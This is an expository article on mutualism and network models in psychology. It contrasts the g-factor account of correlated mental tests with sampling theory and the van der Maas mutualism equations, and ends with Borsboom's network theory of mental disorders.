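# Mutualism and network models: how measures can correlate without a common cause

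## Correlated measures and the idea of a common cause

Mutualism and network models, most of which come from psychology, explain why measurements of the same people correlate by supposing that the measured things affect one another directly. For example, a large vocabulary helps a child follow harder reasoning problems, and practice in reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. The older and more usual explanation is a common cause, a hidden variable that influences all the measures and makes them correlate even if none of them affects the others. For mental tests the hidden variable is general intelligence, and for psychiatric symptoms it is a disorder such as depression.

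The correlations among mental tests are the better documented of the two. People who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do well at recalling digits, rotating shapes in the mind and finding a figure in a cluttered picture. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all mental tests the positive manifold. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe the best-known check, the psychologist John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. The test scores correlated positively in every study, including those by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. The pattern also holds outside rich Western countries. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that 217 adults in Ecuador took eleven tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively.

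The correlations are weaker among people of high ability, a finding known as ability differentiation. *g versus c* points out that the correlation tables of real intelligence tests often contain low, zero or even negative values for particular items, so it is not quite accurate to say that all the correlations are positive.

Psychiatric symptoms also tend to occur together. Someone who has slept badly for weeks is more likely than other people to be tired, have trouble concentrating and feel low, and clinicians call that cluster depression. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that psychologists routinely reason about depression as they do about intelligence, inferring from correlated scores that some underlying attribute must be producing them. Researchers first worked out that reasoning for mental tests, where the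 mathematics is also simplest.

### The one-factor model

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two scores rise together in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. A partial correlation is what remains of the correlation between two variables, $p$ and $q$, after one holds a third variable, $v$, fixed:

$$r_{pq\cdot v} = \frac{r_{pq} - r_{pv}\,r_{qv}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pv}^2)(1-r_{qv}^2)}}$$

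The English psychologist Charles Spearman used this formula in the paper that founded the field, *General Intelligence* (1904). Among 24 village schoolchildren, sex correlated 0.26 with skill at telling apart similar tones, lights and weights, and 0.59 with ratings of the children's intelligence. Sensory skill correlated 0.54 with those ratings. The top line of the formula is 0.26 − 0.59 × 0.54, or about −0.06, and the partial correlation is about −0.09 (Spearman printed −0.07). The link between sex and sensory skill therefore disappears among children of equal rated intelligence.

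Spearman concluded that the sensory difference was a by-product of the difference in intelligence. This makes intelligence a link in a causal chain, since it can hardly cause a child's sex. But the partial correlation would also have vanished if intelligence were a common cause, so Spearman needed outside knowledge, as well as the formula, to distinguish the two.

The one-factor model extends the idea to a whole battery of tests. It treats each person's score on test $i$ as

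$$x_i = \lambda_i f + u_i$$

where $f$ is the factor, $\lambda_i$ is the loading of the test on that factor, and $u_i$ is a unique part that belongs to the test alone (including errors of measurement). The factor is a latent variable, which means that nobody measures it and researchers infer it from the correlations among the things they do measure. Factor analysis is the family of procedures for estimating the loadings. With scores and factor both scaled to a variance of 1, and with unique parts that correlate neither with the factor nor with one another, the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings:

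$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Suppose every test has a loading of 0.7 on the factor. Any two tests then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The factor accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variance of each test, and the unique part accounts for the other 51%. If the factor is held fixed, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0, so among people with the same value of the factor, a high score on one test does not help predict the score on another. This assumption is called local independence. The common-cause reading depends on it because, if the factor is the only reason the tests correlate, no correlation should remain once the factor is fixed.

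Data can contradict the one-factor model. Any four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Under one factor, multiplying the correlations within the two pairs should give the same result each way, because the result always equals the product of all four loadings. Spearman's correlations for classics, French, English and mathematics at a preparatory school give products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close.

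A one-factor model fits larger batteries less well, because tests with similar content correlate more than one factor allows. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* gives a recent example from a large British health study. Even with only four tests, the one-factor model missed two of the fit criteria that the researchers had set in advance. It met them once they allowed two reasoning tests to correlate by 0.17 beyond what the factor implied, which is a small breach of local independence. Psychometricians usually handle such breaches by adding narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, and placing the general factor, *g*, above them.

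Papers on the positive manifold also use the term "dominant first eigenvalue". The first eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen so that people differ on the sum as much as possible. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. For unrelated tests the first eigenvalue is 1, the same as the variance of a single test. For six tests that all correlate 0.49 it is 1 + 5 × 0.49 = 3.45, which is 57.5% of the total variance of 6, while each of the other five eigenvalues is only 0.51. A dominant first eigenvalue means that one number per person recovers much of the information in the battery. The first eigenvalue's share of the total variance is higher than the share due to a factor, because the weighted sum also includes some of the variance unique to each test. In the UK Biobank data the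 two shares were 55% and 40%.

### Summary and cause

A factor can summarise a set of correlations well without corresponding to anything that causes them. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) illustrate this by comparing thermometers with economic indexes. If several poor thermometers are read in many places, factor analysis yields a factor that corresponds to temperature, which does cause the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but a high index does not cause any company to prosper.

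The *g* factor summarizes test scores well. Deary and colleagues say it accounts for about 40% of the variance in diverse batteries, and note that the *g* factors from two different batteries rank people in much the same order. It is less clear how informative these findings are. Kovacs and Conway (2019) stress that a general factor follows mathematically from all-positive correlations, so finding one largely restates the positive manifold.

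A single factor can also account for a large share of the variance without a common cause. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no causal structure behind them. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average. When he limited the correlations to between 0 and 0.5, it still described 29%.

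Deary and colleagues say it is incorrect to call *g* a necessary product of the statistical method. That is compatible with Shalizi's point. Factor analysis does not produce a general factor from unrelated tests, and the positive correlations are a real discovery about people. But given those correlations, factor analysis yields a general factor more or less automatically, so the factor is not separate evidence about what caused them.

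Spearman went further and proposed a cause. He held that the correlations between dissimilar abilities were wholly due to their being "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He deliberately left the psychological nature of this function for later work, and in the 1920s proposed that it was a kind of mental energy. The 1904 paper also briefly raises an alternative. Spearman wrote that two series may correlate because they share a definite substance, as two men's fortunes do when both hold the same stock, or because of "a more complicated interaction of forces". He dismissed the distinction as superficial, but it is important here because a shared substance and an interaction would respond differently to a change in one of the parts.

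The causal reading has persisted, and Arthur Jensen, its most prominent later defender, wrote in 1998 that *g* is perhaps best regarded, causally, as "a source of variance in performance". Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency as what underlies *g*. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues wrote in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that none of these had been generally accepted as the single cause, and fifteen years later Deary and colleagues still called the source of the shared variation a mystery. The case for *g* as a cause has therefore rested heavily on the correlations themselves. The causal reading could still be right, since people measured temperature long before they understood heat.

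The statistician David Bartholomew, who was sympathetic to *g*, argued in a 2004 book that positive correlations give good initial grounds for suspecting a shared latent variable. But the analysis shows only that the data look as they would if *g* existed. Bartholomew conceded that this "leaves open the possibility that some other mechanism could have produced the correlation".

### Tests that draw on overlapping elements

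From the 1910s, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued for one such mechanism, known as sampling theory. He proposed that a mental test draws on many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike developed a similar view.

The arithmetic is short. Let there be $N$ independent elements of equal importance. Test $i$ uses a random fraction $p_i$ of them, and a person's score is the sum of his or her strengths on those elements. Tests $i$ and $j$ then share about $p_i p_j N$ elements. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute by a critic of Thomson, derives the expected correlation:

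$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i p_j N}{\sqrt{p_i N}\,\sqrt{p_j N}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

This has the same form as the one-factor model, with $\sqrt{p_i}$ in place of the loading. If two tests each use 490 of 1,000 elements, they will share about 240. Their correlation is then 240/490, or 0.49, the same as loadings of 0.7 produced above.

Shalizi ran a version of Thomson's model with eleven tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which entered into every test. A single factor described 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.71). A researcher given those scores would have seen every usual sign of a general cause. Shalizi admits that the simulated scores fit the one-factor model too well, because real intelligence batteries generally fail the same statistical test.

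Jensen and another defender of *g*, Hans Eysenck, raised three objections to sampling theory, which van der Maas and colleagues (2006) set out:

- Complex tests have high loadings on *g*, as they should if they use many elements, but some very narrow tests do as well.
- Some tests that seem unrelated, such as scanning a visual display and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
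- Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability. If every test draws at random on the same pool, losing a tenth of the elements should cost every test about a tenth of what it uses.

In 2017 the same research group was less sure that the facts behind these objections are robust. The objection from brain damage seems the most serious. A defender could reply that the elements for one kind of task lie close together in the brain, but then tests no longer sample at random from a single pool, and the derivation above needs changing. The objection about narrow tests can be answered, perhaps too easily, by saying that a test may look narrow and still use many elements. Nobody can count the elements, so the only evidence for how many a test uses is the loading that the number was supposed to explain. Tredoux makes this point and also argues that elements able to help with any test are just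 general ability divided into parts.

The total of all a person's elements does correlate $\sqrt{p_i}$ with each test, exactly as a general factor would, and the correlations between tests vanish on average when the total is held fixed. But the total does not act as a unit, because the elements are independent and strength in one doesn't predict strength in another. Bartholomew later helped to revive Thomson's model, and in *Measuring mental capacity* he and two colleagues concluded that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable but give radically different pictures of how the brain works.

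Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, is the modern relative of sampling theory. It specifies that the overlapping processes are mainly executive ones, which keep attention on a task and hold a goal in mind. Remembering the last word of each sentence while reading the sentences relies on these processes much more than remembering a list of words does, and scores on tasks of the first kind predict intelligence better. Kovacs and Conway also drop Thomson's assumption that processes simply add up. In their model, strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but nothing makes up for a weak executive process, which therefore acts as a bottleneck on tests of every kind. The bottleneck limits people with weak executive processes most, which would explain why tests correlate more at low ability. On this account, *g* is an index of performance and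 causes nothing. The direct evidence is mixed at best. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) re-analysed data from 237 young adults and found that factors for three executive processes had only small and inconsistent correlations with reasoning ability, from .02 to −.22. General slowness of response correlated somewhat more strongly, at −.17 to −.36. However, most of the participants were well educated, and the theory itself would predict a weak bottleneck in such a group.

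### Three sources of correlation

The overlap explanation needs no common cause, but like Spearman's, it assumes that abilities do not affect one another. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed the hypothesis of mutualism, in which abilities that start out uncorrelated come to correlate because each helps the others grow. Network models of mental disorder apply a similar idea to symptoms. For example, sleeplessness can cause fatigue, which makes it harder to concentrate.

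A correlation between two measures may come from a common cause, from overlap in what they measure, or from direct interaction between the things measured. The correlations may look much the same in each case, but the effects of changing something differ. Suppose that coaching improves a child's vocabulary and at first changes nothing else. If a common cause is the only source of the correlation, scores on other tests should stay the same. Under overlap, they should rise only where the other tests draw on the elements that the coaching strengthened. Under direct interaction, they should rise later, as the larger vocabulary helps other abilities develop. The three can also operate together, and van der Maas and colleagues accepted in 2017 that all of them may play a part in intelligence.

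## The mutualism model of intelligence

The mutualism model uses mathematics from ecology, and van der Maas and colleagues introduced it in 2006 with an analogy about lakes. Suppose biologists survey several small lakes in one area, measuring water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals, and find that every measure correlates positively with every other. A factor analysis would yield a general factor on which some lakes score higher than others. The biologists could explain this factor by how the inhabitants affect one another, without concluding that lakes differ in some hidden quantity of fitness. Water plants, for instance, keep the water clear, and clear water lets in the light that the plants need. The analogy is loose because real lakes also have much competition and predation, and van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that an actual survey would not show a simple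 positive manifold.

In the model, cognitive processes take the place of species. A process here is anything that an intelligence test might score, such as memory, perception or reasoning. These processes can help one another as they develop. For example, better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies for a task, and good strategies help a child use short-term memory more effectively.

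### Growth with help from other processes

A process that gets no help follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the level of the process, $dx/dt$ is its rate of change, $a$ sets how steep the growth is, and $K$ is the ceiling. While $x$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the process grows in proportion to its own size. As $x$ approaches $K$, the bracket shrinks to 0 and growth stops. With $a = 6$, $K = 3$ and a starting level of 0.05, the process reaches half its ceiling after about 0.7 arbitrary units of time. Van der Maas and colleagues think of $K$ mainly as a biological limit, such as the speed of neurons or the size of the brain system that a process depends on.

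The full model adds a term for the influence of the other processes:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i\,x_i\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j - x_i}{K_i}\right)$$

- $x_i$ is the level of process $i$, and there are $W$ processes in all.
- $a_i$ is the growth rate of process $i$.
- $K_i$ is the ceiling that process $i$ would reach without help.
- $M_{ij}$ is the effect of process $j$ on the growth of process $i$. A positive value means that $j$ helps $i$, a negative value means that it hinders $i$, and zero means that it has no direct effect.

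The values $M_{ij}$ form the interaction matrix, $M$. Its diagonal is zero because the $-x_i$ in the equation already covers the effect of a process on itself. People differ in their starting levels, growth rates and ceilings, but $M$ is the same for everyone.

The equation is easier to read after some rearrangement:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\left(K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}x_j - x_i\right)$$

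Process $i$ now grows until it reaches $K_i + \sum M_{ij}x_j$ instead of $K_i$, so its limit rises as the other abilities develop.

### The resting state and its correlations

Growth stops when the bracket equals zero, which happens when $K_i = x_i - \sum M_{ij}x_j$ for every process. In matrix form this is $K = (I - M)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Solving for the levels gives the resting state:

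$$x^* = (I-M)^{-1}K$$

The final levels don't depend on the growth rates or starting levels, so two children with the same ceilings end up at the same levels even if one developed much more slowly.

The correlations follow from the same formula. Write $B$ for the matrix $(I-M)^{-1}$. Its entry $b_{ik}$ is the amount by which one extra unit of $K_k$ raises the final level of process $i$. Suppose that the ceilings vary independently across people, with variances that form the diagonal matrix $\Psi$. The covariance matrix of the final levels is then

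$$\Sigma = (I-M)^{-1}\,\Psi\,\left[(I-M)^{-1}\right]^{\mathsf T}$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it has the same sign as the covariance. For a single pair of processes, the formula becomes $\text{cov}(x_i, x_j) = \sum_k b_{ik}\,b_{jk}\,\psi_k$, where $\psi_k$ is the variance of $K_k$. Variances are never negative, so the covariance can be negative only if some of the $b$'s are.

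To see that none of them are when $M$ has no negative entries, one can write the inverse as a series:

$$(I-M)^{-1} = I + M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots$$

The first term, $I$, is the effect of each ceiling on its own process. $M$ contains the direct effects of one process on another, and $M^2$ contains the effects that pass through one intermediate process, since its entry for $i$ and $j$ is the sum of $M_{ik}M_{kj}$ over every $k$. Higher powers contain the effects of longer chains. If no direct effect is negative, no product of direct effects is negative, so all the covariances are zero or greater. Two processes with no direct link will still correlate if a third helps both, or if one affects the other through a chain.

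The series only has a sum if its terms shrink towards zero. Multiplying the first terms by $(I - M)$ shows this:

$$(I-M)(I + M + \dots + M^n) = I - M^{n+1}$$

The right-hand side approaches $I$ only if $M^{n+1}$ approaches zero as $n$ grows. An eigenvalue of $M$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero pattern of levels $v$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$. Each application of $M$ multiplies $v$ by $\lambda$, so the powers of $M$ approach zero only if every eigenvalue is below 1 in size. If the largest exceeds 1, each round of help is bigger than the last and the abilities grow without limit, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction".

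The appendix to the 2006 paper proves that, when no coupling is negative, the series has a sum under the same condition that makes the resting state stable. In the model, therefore, any set of abilities that only help one another and eventually stop growing will show no negative correlations. The proof needs no assumption about how strong the help is or which abilities give it.

### Sixteen equally coupled processes

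Suppose there are 16 processes, every $M_{ij}$ is 0.05, and the ceilings are independent with a mean of 3. If all the processes are at the same level, each receives 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 of that level from the others, and 0.75 is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. On average, the ceiling contributes 3 to a process's level, direct help from other processes adds 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, help that passes through one intermediate process adds 0.75 × 2.25 ≈ 1.69, and so on. The sum is 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12, four times the average level without mutual help.

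With equal couplings, the inverse matrix has a simple form, and the level of each process is

$$x_i^* = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

Any two processes share the total. If each $K$ has a variance of 1, each numerator has a variance of 1 + 0.4 + 0.64 = 2.04, and the numerators of two different processes have a covariance of 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.04. Their correlation is therefore 1.04/2.04, or about 0.51. Although the ceilings are unrelated and each coupling is weak, the final correlations are as large as those produced by a common factor with loadings of 0.71.

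For any equal coupling $m$ the correlation is

$$r = \frac{2c + Wc^2}{1 + 2c + Wc^2}, \qquad c = \frac{m}{1-(W-1)m}$$

and it depends very sharply on $m$:

| Coupling between each pair | Largest eigenvalue | Mean resting level | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 7.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.87 |
| 0.065 | 0.975 | 120 | 0.99 |

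The correlations lie between 0.3 and 0.6 only if the coupling is between about 0.042 and 0.053. At 0.067, growth never stops. The model doesn't explain why the coupling between human abilities should fall within this narrow range, and this seems to be its weakest point. Ecologists have altered the equations to prevent runaway growth, and van der Maas and colleagues cite one result in which a tiny amount of random disturbance is enough to prevent it. But preventing runaway growth doesn't explain why the correlations are moderate.

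The effect of a 0.05 coupling also depends on the number of processes. In a later textbook chapter, the Santa Fe Institute's *Psychological Network Models*, van der Maas repeats the simulation with 12 abilities and 500 people. For 12 abilities and a coupling of 0.05, the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.27. With 100 abilities, any equal coupling above about 0.01 leads to unlimited growth. Nobody knows how many processes a mind contains, so there is no independent way to judge whether a given coupling is plausible.

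The average level depends roughly on the total help each process receives. Rosell-Tarragó, Cozzo and Díaz-Guilera (2018), in *A complex network framework to model cognition*, analysed the equations independently and obtained the same average level, $K/(1-w(N-1))$, where $w$ is the coupling and $N$ the number of processes. If only some pairs are linked, at random, the average number of links per process approximately replaces $N-1$. A hundred processes with 15 links each would therefore settle at about the same average level as the 16 processes above. Rosell-Tarragó and colleagues also found that rescaling the couplings of a separate model, built to explain how exceptional performers develop, gives it an equivalent resting state.

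### The match with a one-factor model

When all couplings in the mutualism model are equal, every process has the same variance and every pair has the same covariance, as in a one-factor model with equal loadings. The mutualism model has two adjustable parameters, the coupling and the variance of the ceilings, and so does the factor model, with its loading and unique variance. For every positive coupling below the limit, some loading gives identical correlations, so the two models fit any set of correlations equally well. They are statistically equivalent, which means that no amount of this kind of data can distinguish them.

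The one-factor model fits the scores exactly, but the total of a person's ceilings is not the factor that the model treats as a common cause. Under the model, the abilities are unrelated among people with the same value of the factor. Among simulated people with the same total, however, the 16 abilities correlate at −1/15, or about −0.07, because a person with a high ceiling in one process must have lower ceilings elsewhere.

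The mutualism model is equivalent to a factor model only for some patterns of coupling. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that if the processes form a circle, with each one helping its neighbours, no factor model implies the same covariances.

### Simulated people

The authors also ran the equations for 1,000 simulated people with 16 processes each. The growth rates had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the ceilings a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the starting levels a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Once growth had stopped, they treated the final levels as test scores and factor-analysed them. They compared three scenarios:

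- With no couplings and independent ceilings, the correlations were close to zero and the data needed no factor.
- With no couplings but ceilings that correlated at 0.5, the test scores also correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted well. This scenario stands for the traditional account, in which some shared resource makes a person good at everything.
- With all couplings at 0.05 and independent ceilings, the correlations were again close to 0.5 and a single factor again fitted well.

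The eigenvalues in the last two scenarios were nearly indistinguishable, so a researcher with only the final scores could not have told which simulation produced them.

Equal couplings are unrealistic, but the result also holds when they vary. When the couplings were drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, about 5% of them were negative, and the correlations were similar on average but more spread out. Using matrices with many zeros, or matrices that differed from person to person, made no qualitative difference. Raising the standard deviation to 0.06 made about a fifth of the couplings negative. The average correlation stayed roughly the same, but more factors were needed to describe the data. A later article on the factor structure of intelligence tests, *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, accordingly describes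 mutualism as a theory in which interactions may be sparse, weak, indirect or one-way.

Van der Maas and colleagues reproduced the hierarchy of factors found in real intelligence batteries by dividing the 16 processes into four groups of four, with couplings of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. Models with one, two or three factors did not fit the resulting data, but a model with four did. The four factors correlated with one another, and a hierarchical model with one general factor above the four also fitted well (p = 0.67).

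The covariance formula gives correlations of about 0.25 within groups and 0.125 between them, so the general factor would account for only about an eighth of the variance of each test, compared with around 40% in real batteries. Raising the couplings to 0.125 within groups and about 0.031 between them closes this gap. The largest eigenvalue rises from 0.48 to 0.75, and the correlations rise to 0.59 and 0.46. Weakening the couplings between groups shrinks the general factor, and removing them entirely leaves four independent abilities with no *g*, as in theories of multiple intelligences. Because the model can fit almost any hierarchy of factors, its compatibility with the known structure of intelligence tests provides little evidence for it.

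Rosell-Tarragó and colleagues studied the same question by giving all the processes identical average properties and changing only which pairs were linked. They could obtain a positive manifold from every type of network they tried, but the number of factors depended on the network's shape. Networks with distinct clusters correspond naturally to the four-group matrix.

### What a high loading means

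In the mutualism model, a test's loading on *g* doesn't show what *g* is. A process can have a high loading because it influences many other processes or because many others influence it. Psychologists often use loadings as a guide anyway. For example, if working memory tests have the highest loadings, they may consider working memory a good candidate for the source of general intelligence.

A process's loading on *g* is not enough to tell how much improving that process would raise other abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues showed this by simulating sixteen processes with couplings that rose in steps of 0.005 from 0.005 to 0.08. In one simulation, the couplings set how strongly each process influenced all the others, so the sixteenth had the most influence. In another, they set how strongly the others influenced each process, so the sixteenth received the most help but gave no more than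 the rest. The sixteenth process had the highest loading on *g* both times, but improving it would have raised the other abilities a good deal in the first case and much less in the second.

The couplings can also be hard to infer from present performance. A skill may depend heavily on short-term memory while a child is learning it and hardly at all once it has become automatic. The correlation between memory and the skill would then persist in adults even though neither still depends on the other. Tests that each measured only one ability would not remove this correlation, as they would under sampling theory, because the abilities themselves have become correlated.

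### How people differ without a general factor

Without *g* in the model, differences in the ceilings must explain why some simulated people are better than others at everything. $M$ is the same for all of them, and the growth rates and starting levels have no effect on the resting state.

In the case with 16 equal couplings, a person's average ability is exactly four times their average ceiling. Suppose someone's ceilings are 4 for four memory processes and 3, the population mean, for the other twelve. Their average ceiling is 3.25, so their average ability is 13, compared with 12 for a typical person. The memory processes settle at about 13.7. The other twelve settle at about 12.8, more than one standard deviation above the mean, because the stronger memory processes raise them even though their own ceilings are average.

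Someone with four high ceilings for language and ordinary ones for memory would have the same average of 13. So would someone with 16 ceilings of 3.25 each. An intelligence test would give all three about the same overall score, though they would have no particular strength in common. Van der Maas and colleagues see this as the fundamental difference between their model and the *g* account, under which people with equal general ability have equal amounts of the same thing. They infer that the failure to find any biological variable equal to *g* supports alternatives such as theirs. The support is fairly weak because a single cause could exist and be hard to measure, but a search for one would certainly fail if the model were right.

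### What would count against the model

The authors named three findings that would be a problem for their theory:

- a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*, which they considered the best way to refute the model
- a correlation between performance in early infancy and intelligence in adulthood
- a strong *g* factor in infancy

The second of these follows from the resting state. Early performance depends mostly on growth rates and starting levels, neither of which affects where development ends. The psychologist Nancy Bayley reported in 1949 that test performance in the first three years of life was essentially uncorrelated with performance at 18. Scores in later childhood have correlations of 0.40 to 0.80 with scores at 18. The model reproduces this increase because ceilings and couplings influence the speed of growth as development proceeds. However, the simulation with correlated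 ceilings and no couplings reproduces it too. The increase results from the logistic curve, so it supports this way of modelling growth but not mutualism in particular.

A strong *g* in infancy would be a problem for the model because the correlations take time to develop, and how much time depends on the coupling. With couplings of 0.05, the first eigenvalue in the simulations rose through much of development and then declined somewhat. Because the evidence on how *g* changes with age is inconsistent, van der Maas and colleagues thought it safer to assume that *g* emerges early and then stays stable. They obtained that pattern by raising the couplings to 0.065, but the final correlations were then 0.99, far higher than those between real tests. Measurement error would lower the observed correlations, though it would have to be very large to bring 0.99 down to 0.5. In its simplest form, the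 model has trouble producing both an early, stable *g* and correlations of a realistic size.

Another objection is that the model is not parsimonious. Sixteen processes have 16 × 15 = 240 couplings, but 16 tests have only 120 correlations, and a theory with more adjustable numbers than facts to explain can fit anything. Its developers gave three replies. First, the model replaces a rather mysterious latent variable with a clear mechanism. Second, theory or experiments can restrict the couplings. If an experiment shows that changing short-term memory alters performance in arithmetic, the corresponding coupling should be positive. Third, if abilities really do help one another, the explanation should be taken seriously however many numbers it needs.

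The second reply is the strongest. Making all the couplings equal reduces 240 numbers to one, so the model becomes as simple as a one-factor model. But the two models are then equivalent, so the correlations can no longer favour mutualism. To be both simple and testable, the model needs couplings based on evidence other than the correlations it is supposed to explain. The 2006 paper did not supply these, and left an inventory of known causal links between abilities to future work.

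### Later versions

Van der Maas and colleagues extended the model in their 2017 review of network models. They separated fluid abilities, which people use to reason about new problems, from crystallized abilities, which consist of acquired knowledge. They also added the environment to the network. A child who is good at basketball tends to get better coaching and so becomes better still, and academic abilities may improve in the same way. Finally, they allowed a single test to draw on several abilities, as sampling theory proposes.

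The extended model also lets some processes be more central than others, with stronger connections to the rest of the network. Working memory is the review's main example, and van der Maas and colleagues accept that its correlation with *g* could then be close to one. In 2006, a variable that correlated perfectly with *g* was supposed to be the best evidence against mutualism. The two statements are not strictly contradictory, but no study with realistic measurement error could distinguish a correlation close to one from a perfect one. Allowing for central processes probably makes the theory more realistic, but it also removes most of its clearest test.

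In the original model, time spent on one ability does not reduce the time available for others. De Ron and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a general modeling framework of resource competition in cognitive development*, added competition for limited resources such as time. Their model still generates a positive manifold, along with distinct phases of development and some patterns of atypical development. In the Santa Fe Institute chapter, van der Maas writes that when abilities compete for scarce resources, extreme specialization may be the default outcome, in which case the balanced development of most children needs an explanation.

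*The Wiring of Intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more radical model, a network of individual facts and procedures, such as 7 + 7 = 14 or the method for carrying a digit, instead of broad abilities. A person has either mastered an item or not, and linked items must be in the same state. For example, a child will get all the sums that depend on a procedure right if they understand it, and all of them wrong if they have misunderstood it. Each person has a separate network, so two people who have mastered the same number of items may know quite different things.

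The positive manifold follows from the rule about linked items. Two items that are connected, directly or through a chain of links, are always in the same state. Two unconnected items match half the time by chance, if mastery and non-mastery are equally likely. The probability that items $i$ and $j$ match is therefore

$$P(x_i = x_j) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(i \leftrightarrow j)$$

where $P(i \leftrightarrow j)$ is the probability that a path connects them. In this simple case, the correlation between the two items across people is equal to $P(i \leftrightarrow j)$, which cannot be negative. A hierarchy of factors appears if links are more likely within a subject such as arithmetic than between subjects. The guarantee comes at the cost of a strict assumption, since people often get one problem right and a closely related one wrong. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving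 networks of human intelligence*, expect learning to remove such inconsistencies as the links rearrange themselves.

In the wiring model, the gap between people also widens as their networks grow, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. It is unclear whether this supports the model, because some studies of schoolchildren find a widening gap and others find a narrowing one. Savi and colleagues concede that the evidence for either is ambiguous.

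Growth is the main unsolved problem for both models. The mutualism equations describe how levels change, but their results about correlations apply to the resting state, and the set of abilities and their couplings normally stay fixed. The wiring model builds the positive manifold into its probabilities for a network of a given size. If items and links are added and removed over time, those probabilities may no longer hold, and the positive manifold is no longer guaranteed. *The Wiring of Intelligence* offered three ways around this problem, but Savi and colleagues wrote two years later that all three have limitations and that a solution may require different mathematics.

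## Mental disorders as networks of symptoms

In the mutualism model, each person's abilities grow until they settle at one level. But people can be well for years, become depressed for some months and then recover. In *Comorbidity*, Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues (2010) started from mutualism to develop a theory of mental disorders. They proposed that a network of symptoms has at least two resting states, one with the disorder and one without it.

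In the network theory of mental disorders, symptoms cause one another and can form loops. For example, lost sleep leads to poor concentration, which can lead to worry and feelings of inferiority, and these cause more sleepless nights. Depression is the state in which such symptoms keep one another going.

Borsboom (2017) explains in *A network theory of mental disorders* that a lung tumour causes chest pain, breathlessness and the coughing up of blood, and that these symptoms all fade if treatment destroys the tumour. In the network theory, depression has no comparable common cause, so Cramer and colleagues describe symptoms as parts of the disorder rather than measurements of it.

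Under a strict common-cause model, insomnia and fatigue should be unrelated among people who are equally depressed. Cramer and colleagues find this hard to believe, because losing sleep makes people tired. The body's regulation of sleep presumably connects the two symptoms, but they still call a link direct if one symptom really does affect the other.

The theory also changes what a symptom count means. Suppose Alice has a depressed mood and has lost interest in things, while Bob is restless and has weight problems. Both have two symptoms of depression, but Alice's are more strongly linked to the other symptoms, so she is more likely to develop a full depression. A model in which all symptoms are interchangeable signs of one disorder would not capture this difference.

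### Borsboom's five principles

Borsboom, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, later condensed the theory into five principles:

1. Interactions between the components of a network describe mental disorders best.
2. The components are the symptoms that current diagnostic manuals list.
3. Symptoms have direct causal effects on one another.
4. Some symptoms have tighter connections than others, and clinicians recognise the tightly connected groups as disorders.
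5. In strongly connected networks, symptoms keep one another active after the original trigger has gone. This is a case of hysteresis, in which the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

Here, one symptom causes another if changing the first would change the probability of the second. The mechanism may be biological, psychological or even legal, as when heroin dependence leads to trouble with the police.

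Borsboom's "external field" consists of influences that are neither symptoms nor part of a symptom or of a link between symptoms. It includes events such as losing a partner, and it can include processes inside the body, such as inflammation, because "external" only means outside the network.

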